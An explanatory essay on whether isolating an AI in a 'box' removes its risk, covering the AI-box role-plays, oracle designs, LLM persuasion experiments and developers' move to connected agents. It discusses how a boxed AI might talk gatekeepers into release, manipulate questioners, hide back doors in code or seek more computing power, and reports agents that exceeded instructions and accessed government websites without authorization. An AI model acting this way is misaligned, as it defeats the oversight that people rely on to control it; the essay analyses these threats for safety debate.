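# "Just keep the AI in a box": the containment objection to AI risk

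## The proposal to isolate AI, and what it assumes

An AI box is an isolated computer system that runs an AI and gives it few, restricted ways to affect the outside world. The idea comes from the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control. Researchers who worry about this expect that someone will eventually build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They fear that it will be misaligned, meaning it will pursue aims its makers did not intend. A common reply is that the AI is only a program on a computer, so its makers can lock the computer in a room, give it no internet connection or tools, and let a few careful people read what it writes. The containment objection is the claim that isolating an AI, or keeping it off the internet, removes the risk from it.

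The objection is appealing because a program can act on the world only through its connections to other systems. It can move money only if someone connects it to a bank, and it can copy itself to another machine only if the two are linked. Without these connections, it seems unable to hurt anyone, and laboratories take a similar approach to lethal viruses. Isolation also spares the developer the harder job of working out what the AI's goals are, since it cannot act on them.

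In *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, a podcast episode of 6 February 2018, Sam Harris put the everyday version of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and a long-standing critic of the containment objection (transcript in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, 2018). Harris said that anyone building a system that might become superintelligent should build it without access to the internet, the financial markets or people's bank records. He called this both plausible and necessary. Yudkowsky replied that it would not save anyone from something significantly smarter than they are. A person can accept Harris's advice to builders and still reject the containment objection, which claims that putting the AI in a box removes the danger.

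### Kinds of box

Boxes restrict an AI in different ways. An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside, so a person has to carry data in and out by hand. A sandbox is software meant to limit what a program inside it can reach. The program may run on a networked machine, but the sandbox blocks its requests for files or connections, so the protection is only as good as the sandbox's code. A box can also let the AI communicate, only by text, with a gatekeeper, a person who has the power to release it. An oracle AI is allowed only to answer questions. A cautious developer could combine all of these by running an oracle AI in a sandbox on an air-gapped machine with one gatekeeper.

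In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a strict oracle. It can read all the information humanity has collected but cannot write to any of it, and it answers every question with yes, no or a probability. Even this oracle has a channel, meaning any route by which an AI's output can affect the world, including text that a person reads and acts on. Each yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so twenty answers can single out one option from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). People who follow the answers are therefore letting the machine choose among many courses of action.

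People often treat boxing an AI and switching it off as the same proposal. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Switching an AI off depends on someone noticing trouble while the switch still works, whereas a box applies from the start. Russell thinks the switch would fail because a superintelligent machine would foresee the attempt and take steps to prevent it, since it could not achieve the objective its makers gave it while off. To take those steps, the machine would have to act on the world, which a box is supposed to prevent. Anyone who relies on the switch therefore also relies on some kind of box to keep the switch working.

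Containment is meant for an AI whose aims are bad or unknown. Giving the AI safe aims is a different plan, which tries to change what the machine does with whatever reach it has. Russell, for example, proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so would be evidence that it was about to do something they did not want.

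### The argument in four premises

According to the containment objection, an advanced AI may be misaligned but poses no serious risk, because its developers can isolate it. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. Guards: the people in charge will not let the AI out.
2. Use: a sealed AI still delivers what its developers built it for, and its output does no harm.
3. Willingness: every developer who matters will seal its AI and keep it sealed.
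4. Walls: the technical isolation holds.

The containment objection assumes that a boxed AI can be both harmless and useful. It has to be useful because nobody would pay to build a machine that did nothing. But these two requirements are in tension, since the more people rely on the AI's output, the more ways that output can do damage. If a company runs software written by a sealed AI, that software affects the outside world even though the AI stays in the box. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as the questioner does. If it does not, people have to foresee the consequences of ideas that no human could have come up with.

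The proposal assumes that every developer able to build a dangerous AI will be willing to isolate it. A perfect box in one laboratory offers no protection from an equally capable system that a rival runs with a web connection.

Isolation removes the risk only if all four premises are true, which can be much less likely than any single one being true. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. They are probably not independent, since an AI clever enough to persuade a guard to release it may also be clever enough to find a hole in the software. Depending on how the possible failures overlap, the chance could be anywhere from 60 per cent (if no two ever occur together) to 90 per cent (if all four always do). The box also has to hold for as long as the AI runs. If it has a 1 per cent chance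 of failing each year, independent from year to year, the chance that it holds for twenty years is about 82 per cent.

The claim that isolation lowers the risk requires much less. It can be true even with imperfect guards and leaky walls, if the box blocks some harmful actions by some AIs or delays an escape long enough for somebody to notice. But the box must not create more danger than it prevents, which it could do by making its owners careless or by slowing them down so much that a less careful developer finishes first.

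Russell defends something like this weaker claim. He raises three difficulties for oracles:

- An oracle would study its own hardware and the people questioning it as assiduously as people study their world.
- An oracle rewarded for quick, accurate answers would have an incentive to break out and get more computing power, and to control its questioners so that they asked only easy questions.
- Nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans.

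As a partial remedy, he suggests restricting the oracle to conclusions that follow from the information it has, and checking mathematically that its algorithm satisfies the restriction. Even then, some process has to select which calculations to run, and that process has its own incentive to acquire computing power.

Russell would still build an oracle. In 2018, a workshop held by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley asked participants what they would do if they knew for certain that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. Russell said he would persuade developers to hold off on AI that chooses its own actions in the real world and to build an oracle instead, while working to make the oracle provably safe. He thought developers might agree because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and that it would almost certainly be easier to control. The estimate of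 trillions depends on Use, and the hope that developers would settle for an oracle depends on Willingness, but Russell's proposal requires only that relying on these premises improve the odds.

### Two exchanges before 2002

The AI box became famous through role-plays that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, but people had already been arguing about its premises for years. In 1998 Brian Atkins wrote to an internet mailing list about securely containing a superintelligent AI. Many members seemed to think it would break out no matter what anyone did, which Atkins found hard to believe.

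Yudkowsky answered with four problems. Sun had announced a flaw in Java, a programming language he described as designed for security, and if even Java had holes, he saw no reason to stake the planet on a program. He also argued that an AI that fully understood human persuasion could work the people outside the box like puppets, and would need only one of them to make an opening. Even flawless software might not be enough, he thought, because hardware is physical. Codebreakers had already worked out attacks that use radiation to cause errors in a hardened chip's calculations and then exploit those errors, and a superintelligence might find physical effects that nobody had thought to guard against.

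His last problem was speed. Java ran about ten times slower than the language C++, and Yudkowsky guessed that a sandbox fit for a superintelligence, with Java running on simulated hardware, would slow the AI by a factor of a thousand. He thought less scrupulous groups would then have theirs ten years earlier. These numbers reflect 1990s computing, and isolation now slows software far less. But the worry about rivals doesn't depend on them, and it is the only one of the four that also counts against the weaker claim. If a careful group loses its lead to a reckless one by boxing its AI, the box could leave the world in more danger than before.

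Yudkowsky left some room for doubt about escape, conceding that "no matter what you do" might be going too far and allowing perhaps a 5 per cent chance that nothing would go wrong. He gave no calculation for that figure, which reads as a flourish. The reasoning behind it is sounder. Someone can argue that any particular problem will probably not arise, but the planet's safety would depend on none of them arising.

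His list bears on Guards, Walls and Willingness, but it leaves out whether a sealed AI would be worth having. That question came up in October 2000 in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Dan Fabulich's (2000) reply to another mailing-list writer, James Rogers. Rogers had seen no convincing argument that an AI's growth couldn't be controlled, since an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. He proposed hard limits on its resources until better safeguards existed, and thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful. It could even help raise the money to start moving people off the Earth. Rogers wanted to be watching from a very safe distance before anyone unleashed an unconstrained one, so he plainly expected the limits to be temporary.

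Fabulich joked about an AI that hacks its way out with an LED and a ballpoint pen, but he also considered an AI that argues for its freedom. If its arguments reached a wider public, he doubted that a liberal democracy could keep it locked up while it begged for a little access, even monitored access ("Just a web browser!"). Developers have since given their models browsers. The captors could cut off all communication, he wrote, but then they would own a "giant space heater" and might as well terminate the AI.

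The space-heater point is right about a box with no output at all, but Rogers had not proposed one. An oracle has more access to the outside world than such a box and less than an AI with a web browser. Fabulich did show that people will have to decide again and again how much access to allow, with a reason each time to allow slightly more. He offered no evidence for his forecast that the AI would "probably succeed" in talking its way out.

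### Who makes the objection

Among well-known people, the strong claim is easier to find in critics' accounts than in anyone's own defence of it. Russell lists boxing, separately from switching off, among the easy solutions people think of when they first grasp the risk, and he includes himself among those who look for one. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) on 17 March that for a long time people told him no one would be "dumb enough" to put such an AI on the internet. The transcript among the museum's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) attributes this remark to another panellist, Eric Schmidt, but the speaker goes on to make Soares's case. Those people were asserting Willingness, and they treated it as too obvious to need an argument.

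Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on the same evening that there was plenty of evidence that a superintelligence "can be contained". He may not have meant keeping it in a box. He had already said that AI would control AI, and he went on to say that human values must shape the technology and that people should stop and regulate it otherwise.

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who hosts these debates, used to make the switch-off objection himself. Closing the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018) on 13 February, he told the audience he had publicly said he did not fear AI, because he could unplug an unruly one or shoot it. He changed his mind after listening to Harris's podcast, in which Harris put Tyson's remark to Yudkowsky and brought up the box. Tyson was now convinced that the AI "gets out of the box every time". He said it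 would understand his feelings and needs, and could find the argument that made him want to release it. He compared people to chimpanzees who have agreed to stay out of a suspicious room but walk in when somebody throws in a banana.

The banana example illustrates how a cleverer party can find a move that the other side never considered, but it does not show that such a move always exists. The two role-plays Yudkowsky had described to Harris are weak evidence for "every time." In each, Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper over a chat program. Both volunteers let him out, though they had been sure beforehand that they would keep him in.

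## Could an AI talk its way out? The AI-box role-plays

The Guards premise, that the people in charge will not let the AI out, can look like the safest of the four, because a gatekeeper who wants to contain an AI only has to keep saying no. By 2002 Yudkowsky had heard this argument so often that he offered to bet against it.

### The bet and its rules

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message of 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote out the kind of conversation that led to the bet. One person suggests running the AI on sealed hardware, with a single line to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, the usual word then for a superintelligence, would make them want to release it. The first person cannot imagine any words that would do this, so the second offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the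 first person, as gatekeeper, has not released it by the end.

The people Yudkowsky was arguing with planned to let the AI out once it had satisfied them, so they had reason to listen to it and treat what it wrote as evidence. A guard ordered never to open the box has an easier job, and the games are less direct evidence about that case.

Before the first two games, the players agreed only that they would talk for at least two hours and that neither would reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. Under it, the human who plays the AI, called the AI party, may lie freely but may not use real bribes or real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper may resist with logic or illogic, flatly refuse, or drop out of character, but must keep talking until the two hours are up. The AI party may then continue for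 as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. If the gatekeeper wants to test the imaginary AI, the AI party supplies the result.

Michael Wiik, another member of the list, called all this ridiculous, since an AI party who lies might also be lying about having agreed to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that cheating would not help, because the AI party wins only when the gatekeeper sends a message admitting to the release. He also said he wanted to disprove the people who kept telling him they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would persuade them against their will.

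### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew about Russell's game and still thought that nothing could persuade him, but he let Yudkowsky out too. According to Yudkowsky, that took about four hours. In both games, Yudkowsky would have paid the stake if he had failed, so the gatekeepers gave up only a small prize by releasing him.

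Yudkowsky then played three more games, which he described years later in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He didn't think they sincerely believed that even a superintelligence would fail to persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped, saying that he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

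Yudkowsky won three of his five games, so Tyson's belief that the AI "gets out of the box every time" is wrong even about him. No AI took part in these games, although a University of Arizona (2024) article describes the experiment as a measure of how well an AI bot can persuade a human to release it.

The two losses suggest that money makes gatekeepers harder to persuade, but five games are too few to establish it. Even if the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, Yudkowsky would win both low-stakes games 30 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out in the third game. Shulman intended to be indifferent to the money because he was interested in the methods, and he doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anybody with a serious reason outside the game to win. If Shulman's account is right, Yudkowsky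 has never beaten an opponent who badly wanted to keep the money.

Shulman also still favoured boxing AIs. He wrote that the game provides "a bit of evidence" but does not show that boxing is useless, especially if boxing means more than one guard at a terminal. He expected it to work better on modestly superhuman systems, and thought it took little enough effort to be worth trying on stronger ones. He said that most of the people he had talked to about it at two of the field's main research institutes agreed.

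### Other players

Ron Garret, a blogger who found Yudkowsky's wins hard to believe, tried playing the AI himself. In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Garret (2008) reports that he failed to get out but came away sure that a superhuman AI would escape easily. His loss gave him little reason to think so, but how it felt to play the part changed his mind.

The most active later player was Tuxedage, a member of the forum LessWrong. In September 2013, Tuxedage announced two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but one of them was as gatekeeper, against an AI party who gave up after 80 minutes. Tuxedage later reported three wins and three losses overall, including that gatekeeper win, which leaves two wins and three losses as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described losing to a housemate, Ra, after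 about four hours in separate rooms, with no money at stake.

| Date | Player reporting | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Garret | AI party | Not released |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | AI party | Not released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Gatekeeper | AI party conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | AI party | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | AI party (two games) | Not released in either |
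| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | AI party | Released |
| 2024 | Datawitch | Gatekeeper | Released the AI |

There may also have been a long series of games in 2002. In the comments under Tuxedage's announcement, one reader recalled a blogger who had played the AI against several gatekeepers, probably all from outside the LessWrong community. As the reader remembered it, everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who considered artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss it further. The reader called this memory "extremely fallible", and another commenter traced it to a mailing-list post of July 2002. If the memory is accurate, the series is the most striking result anyone has had, but the recollection is weak evidence.

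Nobody can reliably say how often the AI wins, because nobody knows how many games people have played. A gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to report. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023), an essay on who ought to guard an AI, puts the AI's win rate at about half. Under Datawitch's post, one commenter said they had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had done the same without reporting it. Another had easily beaten a friend around 2015.

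A made-up example shows how far this can distort the count. Suppose people play 200 games and the AI party wins ten of them, or 5 per cent. If all ten wins reach a forum but only one in ten of the 190 losses does, readers will see ten wins and 19 losses, and conclude that the AI gets out about a third of the time. In September 2013 Tuxedage, who had looked into the history, thought that only two people, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, had ever won as the AI in a great many games, but then learned of one more. The players were also self-selected. Tuxedage picked the opponents who offered the most money, and Yudkowsky's came to him because they were curious or disagreed.

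### What a single release can refute

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but one honest case can refute a sweeping claim. Someone who says that no words could ever persuade them to open the box, and then opens it after four hours of conversation, was wrong. Such a case also makes the next person's certainty less convincing, since Russell and McFadzean had felt certain too.

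Even gatekeepers who win sometimes learn that failing to think of a persuasive argument doesn't mean none exists. Alexei paid $300 to play Tuxedage in September 2013, expecting an easy victory, and won. In a testimony that Tuxedage published, he said afterwards that he had judged his chances by whether he could think of an argument that would persuade him, and that this was a terrible method.

These games can't show how often real guards would fail. When a human AI party wins, a superintelligence in the same position could presumably do at least as well. The lost games are little evidence for Guards, though, because a superintelligence might succeed where Yudkowsky could not. The inference from the won games assumes that the position is the same, and most of the criticism is about that assumption.

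### Secrecy, commitment and stakes

The secrecy has annoyed people from the start. When a list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he did not want readers saying that they would never have fallen for that. Without a transcript, readers cannot as easily convince themselves that they are immune. This is a fair point about readers, since a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would not apply to a real guard.

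Garret pressed this objection on LessWrong, writing that conspiracy theories survive even when the data are public, so a secret dataset has no chance of dispelling them. Silas Barta, another commenter in the thread, suggested that Yudkowsky might have won just by convincing his opponents that an AI victory would draw attention to the danger. A gatekeeper who cared about AI risk could then open the box with a clear conscience, and outsiders would learn nothing about how real guards would behave.

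Shulman answered the suspicion of collusion by arguing that if Yudkowsky had been arranging his wins, he would hardly have gone on to play and lose two expensive games. That makes outright fakery unlikely, but a gatekeeper could still have given in sincerely for the sake of publicity. Tuxedage had a former opponent read the logs of the game against SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost in September 2013, and confirm that both players had followed the rules. A commenter under Datawitch's post suggested going further by having a trusted reader publish answers to a few specific questions, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. This is a good idea, and it would keep most of the conversation private. Datawitch preferred to keep the whole conversation private because it included things Datawitch wouldn't have said in front of an audience.

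Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the 2002 mailing list, admired the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and supply reasons for holding out, so that everyone could see how strong the commitment was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

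The game's stakes differ from a real guard's in ways that could make a gatekeeper either more or less likely to release the AI. Nobody in a chat room believes that typing a sentence will release a dangerous machine, while a real guard would have that to fear. However, Shulman pointed out that betting money on the game distorts it in the opposite direction. A gatekeeper may come to think that the imaginary world would be better off with the AI released, and refuse anyway to save $5,000. A real guard would have no such bet to protect, and might also have much to gain from freeing an AI that turned out to be friendly. Datawitch added that the game is easier for the gatekeeper than the real job would be, because it lasts only a few hours, while a guard could work eight-hour shifts for years against something cleverer than Ra.

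A less noticed weakness is the rule that the AI party supplies the results of tests. It can declare that its makers built it carefully or that it passed its safety checks, and the gatekeeper is supposed to play along. A real AI couldn't make these claims true by stating them. Alexei worried about this and got the rule reversed for his game, so that he decided the facts of the imagined world, and he thought he would have lost otherwise. If he was right, gatekeepers in the standard game lose partly because the AI party has a power that a real boxed AI would have only if it could tamper with the tests.

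### Who should stand guard

Nearly all the known gatekeepers came from the circles in which people discuss AI risk. *AI-box experiment*, an article on the sceptical site RationalWiki, emphasises this, contrasting Yudkowsky's wins over followers with his losses to outsiders. But the opponents who beat him also had far more money at stake, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that people who enjoy strange scenarios and take pride in changing their minds when they hear a good argument are the wrong people to guard a hostile intelligence. It favours guards with a simple morality and no taste for debate, perhaps people trained as prison officers or spies.

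The essay's other argument is a hypothetical in which Yudkowsky is jailed for tax evasion. If he can talk his way out of a box half the time, he should be able to talk a guard into unlocking the door within a few hours. The essay argues that he probably couldn't, since guards seldom free anyone voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are.

Commenters on the essay replied that a guard who frees a prisoner is almost sure to be caught and punished, while most prisoners have little to offer a guard and, if freed, would spend the rest of their lives in hiding. Another commenter pointed out that a laboratory could also threaten its gatekeepers with prosecution. That seems right, so the role-plays test a guard without any of the conditions that make prison guards reliable.

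The same comparison came up in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game forum. A member called Arenamontanus observed that a jail has rules, checks and penalties for disloyal staff, so a prisoner who wins over one guard still has to get past the others. Another member noted that therapists talk to prisoners all the time but never hold the keys. An AI laboratory could copy this by giving the power of release to people who never read what the AI writes. However, a loyal guard without keys might still carry out harmful instructions.

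The prison comparison therefore weakens the role-plays as a model of competent security and supports the claim that well-organised guards lower the risk. It gives much less support to the claim that guards eliminate the risk, because prisoners do sometimes escape, and no prison has ever held an inmate far more capable than its whole staff.

Some people think the role-plays did harm by making boxes look hopeless. *Here is my read on the history of the AI boxing debate*, a forum comment, agrees that Yudkowsky was right about superintelligence but suggests that technology optimists concluded they didn't need to bother with boxes at all. It speculates that OpenAI might have been slower to connect its models to the internet if safety researchers had campaigned for isolation, though it says nobody can know.

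### Experiments on AI persuasion

In the role-plays a person played the AI, but researchers can now test real language models as persuaders, with control groups and published methods. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, covering trivia, misleading puzzles and forecasts. Some worked alone. The rest chatted during the quiz with either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

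People chose the answer Claude argued for on 67.5 per cent of questions, and the answer human persuaders argued for on 59.9 per cent. The gap was wider when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, with Claude succeeding on 45.7 per cent of questions and the humans on 35.4 per cent. People would have got many of those questions wrong anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. This fell to 62.4 per cent when a human misled them and 55.1 per cent when Claude did, so Claude reduced the number of correct answers by about 15 in every hundred and the human persuaders by about eight.

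A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek had no significant advantage overall, but it was better at promoting wrong answers (34.7 per cent against 28.2 per cent on the kinds of question both experiments used). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies find models at least as persuasive as people while others find them less persuasive, and that context explains much of the variation.

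These figures don't measure how likely a guard would be to open a box. The quiz takers had a mild warning, since they knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. But they had to choose one of two answers, often without knowing which was right, so it made sense to listen to advice. A guard, by contrast, can always safely do nothing. On the other hand, the model had only a few minutes per question, and newer models are far more capable.

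A stronger warning may help less than one would hope. David Rand, who had used GPT-4 Turbo to talk people out of conspiracy theories, told Nieman Lab in 2024 about a then-unpublished follow-up in which the AI still changed people's minds after his team had told them it would try. But those participants had no duty to hold firm, and the AI usually had the evidence on its side because most of the beliefs it argued against were false.

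Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, which is the most useful finding for a guard. It began at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, these people went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. People seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable and given its advice less weight.

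But the decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers, and people went on trusting it about as much as before when it argued for right ones. If a boxed AI gave sound advice for a year and lied only once, when it asked for something important, its guard would have no earlier lie to learn from.

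## Is an isolated AI worth building, and do developers isolate theirs?

Even a guard who never lets the AI out has to use its answers, or there would be no reason to run it. The Use premise depends on whether those answers can be both valuable and harmless, and the Willingness premise depends on whether developers will isolate their models knowing how much money they could make from connected ones.

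### "Safe, but useless"

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), disputes both premises. It begins with an AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete and which nobody is ever allowed near. That AI would have no effect on the world, so it would be "safe, but useless", like Fabulich's space heater. It couldn't cure cancer, because that would be an effect on the world.

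Now suppose the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and her employers hope to get technology through her that no human could have built alone. To help build it, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the world through her ordinary work, without persuading her to let it out of the box.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had a similar worry in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that a prisoner whose mind ran a million times faster than his captors' could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

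Whether Alice loses the safety of isolation when she lets the AI affect the world depends on how well she can check its work, so the supplement's conclusion that anyone who uses the AI this way loses that safety is too strong. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Few people can see which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 does. If Alice can check the AI's work this thoroughly, she is using it as a tool; otherwise, she is acting on its behalf. A superintelligence is most valuable for the work she can't check.

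### An oracle with six replies

One possible middle ground is to limit how much the AI can say. Suppose an oracle may answer only "yes", "no", "maybe", "I don't know", "the first option" or "the second option". Each answer carries at most log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6. Twenty answers carry at most about 52 bits, enough for six letters at the usual eight bits per letter.

Nobody can spell out a computer virus or a cure in six letters. The table shows how many answers some larger messages would need if people agreed beforehand to read the six replies as digits.

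| Message | Bits | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which molecule to pick from a list of a million | 20 | 8 |
| The order of the 51 amino acids in insulin | 220 | 86 |
| A ten-kilobyte computer program | 80,000 | about 31,000 |

In the top row, eight answers are enough to pick a drug candidate from a million that chemists have already drawn up, which could save years of work. The worst a hostile oracle could do is pick the most harmful molecule on the list, and people would test it before giving it to patients. So a tightly restricted oracle can be worth having, provided that people supply the options and the oracle only chooses among them.

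The restriction weakens with use, though. A laboratory that asked 100 questions a day would reach 31,000 in about ten months. Counting bits also doesn't show how much depends on an answer. If engineers ask whether a new reactor is safe to start and trust the reply, a single wrong "yes" can do enormous damage.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a low-bandwidth oracle of roughly this kind and a second design, called a counterfactual oracle. They expect most oracles to have an incentive to manipulate their users through their answers. The counterfactual oracle is supposed to lack this incentive because it chooses each answer as if nobody would read it.

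A developer could set this up by hiding a few randomly chosen answers from everyone. Once the outcome is known, an automatic process scores the hidden answers against it, and only those scores count as reward. The oracle can't predict which answers will be hidden. Manipulating readers earns it no reward, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

This works for forecasts, such as next month's wheat price, where the outcome becomes known whether or not anyone saw the prediction, but not for inventions, because nobody can test a design without building it. It also assumes that the oracle cares about the reward its makers chose. People want a box because a misaligned AI may care about something else, and in that case the scoring rule gives no protection.

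### Work that can be checked, and work that can't

A proof of any length can be checked without trusting its author. To use a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, discussed in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Even a reader who suspected every agent of malice could accept the new proof after confirming only that the formal statement is Fermat's, that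 the proof adds no axioms of its own, and that the checker works.

A sealed AI could prove theorems. Its owners could run the proof checker on a second isolated machine and release only the verdict, so that no human would read anything the AI wrote. The remaining risks are a bug in the checker and theorems that are dangerous because they are true, such as one showing that a widely used encryption method is easy to break.

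A drug design has no equivalent of the checker, because nobody can write "safe in the human body" as a formal statement. People have to run trials instead, and a trial covers only some patients for a few years. Large programs are nearly as hard to check. Suppose an AI hides a back door that opens when the program receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The buyers could demand a proof that the program meets a specification, but the proof would cover only what they had thought to specify.

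This leaves room for contained oracles, whose defenders have mostly made cautious claims. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds the safeguard of building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch a lie told by one oracle, but perhaps not a lie that they all had the same reason to tell.

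Some defenders go further and want containment to be the main safety strategy for now. Their best argument is that even partial containment gives people more time, whereas an AI with partly right values could be a catastrophe. They also think containment is a better-defined task, since an engineer knows how to cut a network cable and nobody yet knows how to write down human values. This is a good argument that isolation reduces risk. It doesn't show that isolation can be the main strategy, because the oracles that come closest to being safe choose from lists, make forecasts or prove theorems, and developers want to sell much more than that.

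### Why developers connect their models

The supplement's answer to whether developers will isolate their AIs is "They won't." It argues that an AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web makes more money than one that can't, and that a company that isolated its model would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor.

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and only one isolates its model from the internet. Customers who want an assistant to book their flights go to the company with the connected model, which then has more money for chips and researchers. If both companies had isolated their models, either could have won those customers by connecting its own. Each company therefore does better by connecting its model, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither did. Defenders of containment often accept this and conclude that governments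 would have to require isolation, as they require safety measures at nuclear plants.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". Developers' actions since 2021 fit the prediction well. OpenAI began in 2021 with WebGPT, a research model that looked things up in a text-only browser. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that it was connecting ChatGPT to twelve outside companies' services, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI wrote that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch, and it cited its own working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them.

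OpenAI knew that connecting ChatGPT to outside tools could be dangerous, and chose to limit the connections instead of going without them. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch web pages but could not submit forms. Its code interpreter, which let ChatGPT write and run programs, worked in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the sandbox less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

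Developers loosened the limits over the next two years. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. From January 2025 OpenAI's Operator did much the same in a web browser. By the end of that year, OpenAI's later ChatGPT Agent had a virtual browser that could act on websites and a sandboxed command line with limited network access, whereas the 2023 code interpreter had no network access.

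By September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Those agents were therefore connected to the web.

### How common access is

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. All 30 could write to a computer and choose their own tools, but both abilities were requirements for inclusion, so the finding is not evidence of how common such access is among AI products in general.

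Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. All five browser agents can click, type and move around web pages, and users can't easily interrupt two of them once they have started. Six of the 30 identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them hard to tell from human visitors.

The documentation for only nine of the 30 mentions a sandbox or similar isolation. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so some of the other 21 may have undocumented sandboxes. But a company that considered isolation a selling point would presumably mention it.

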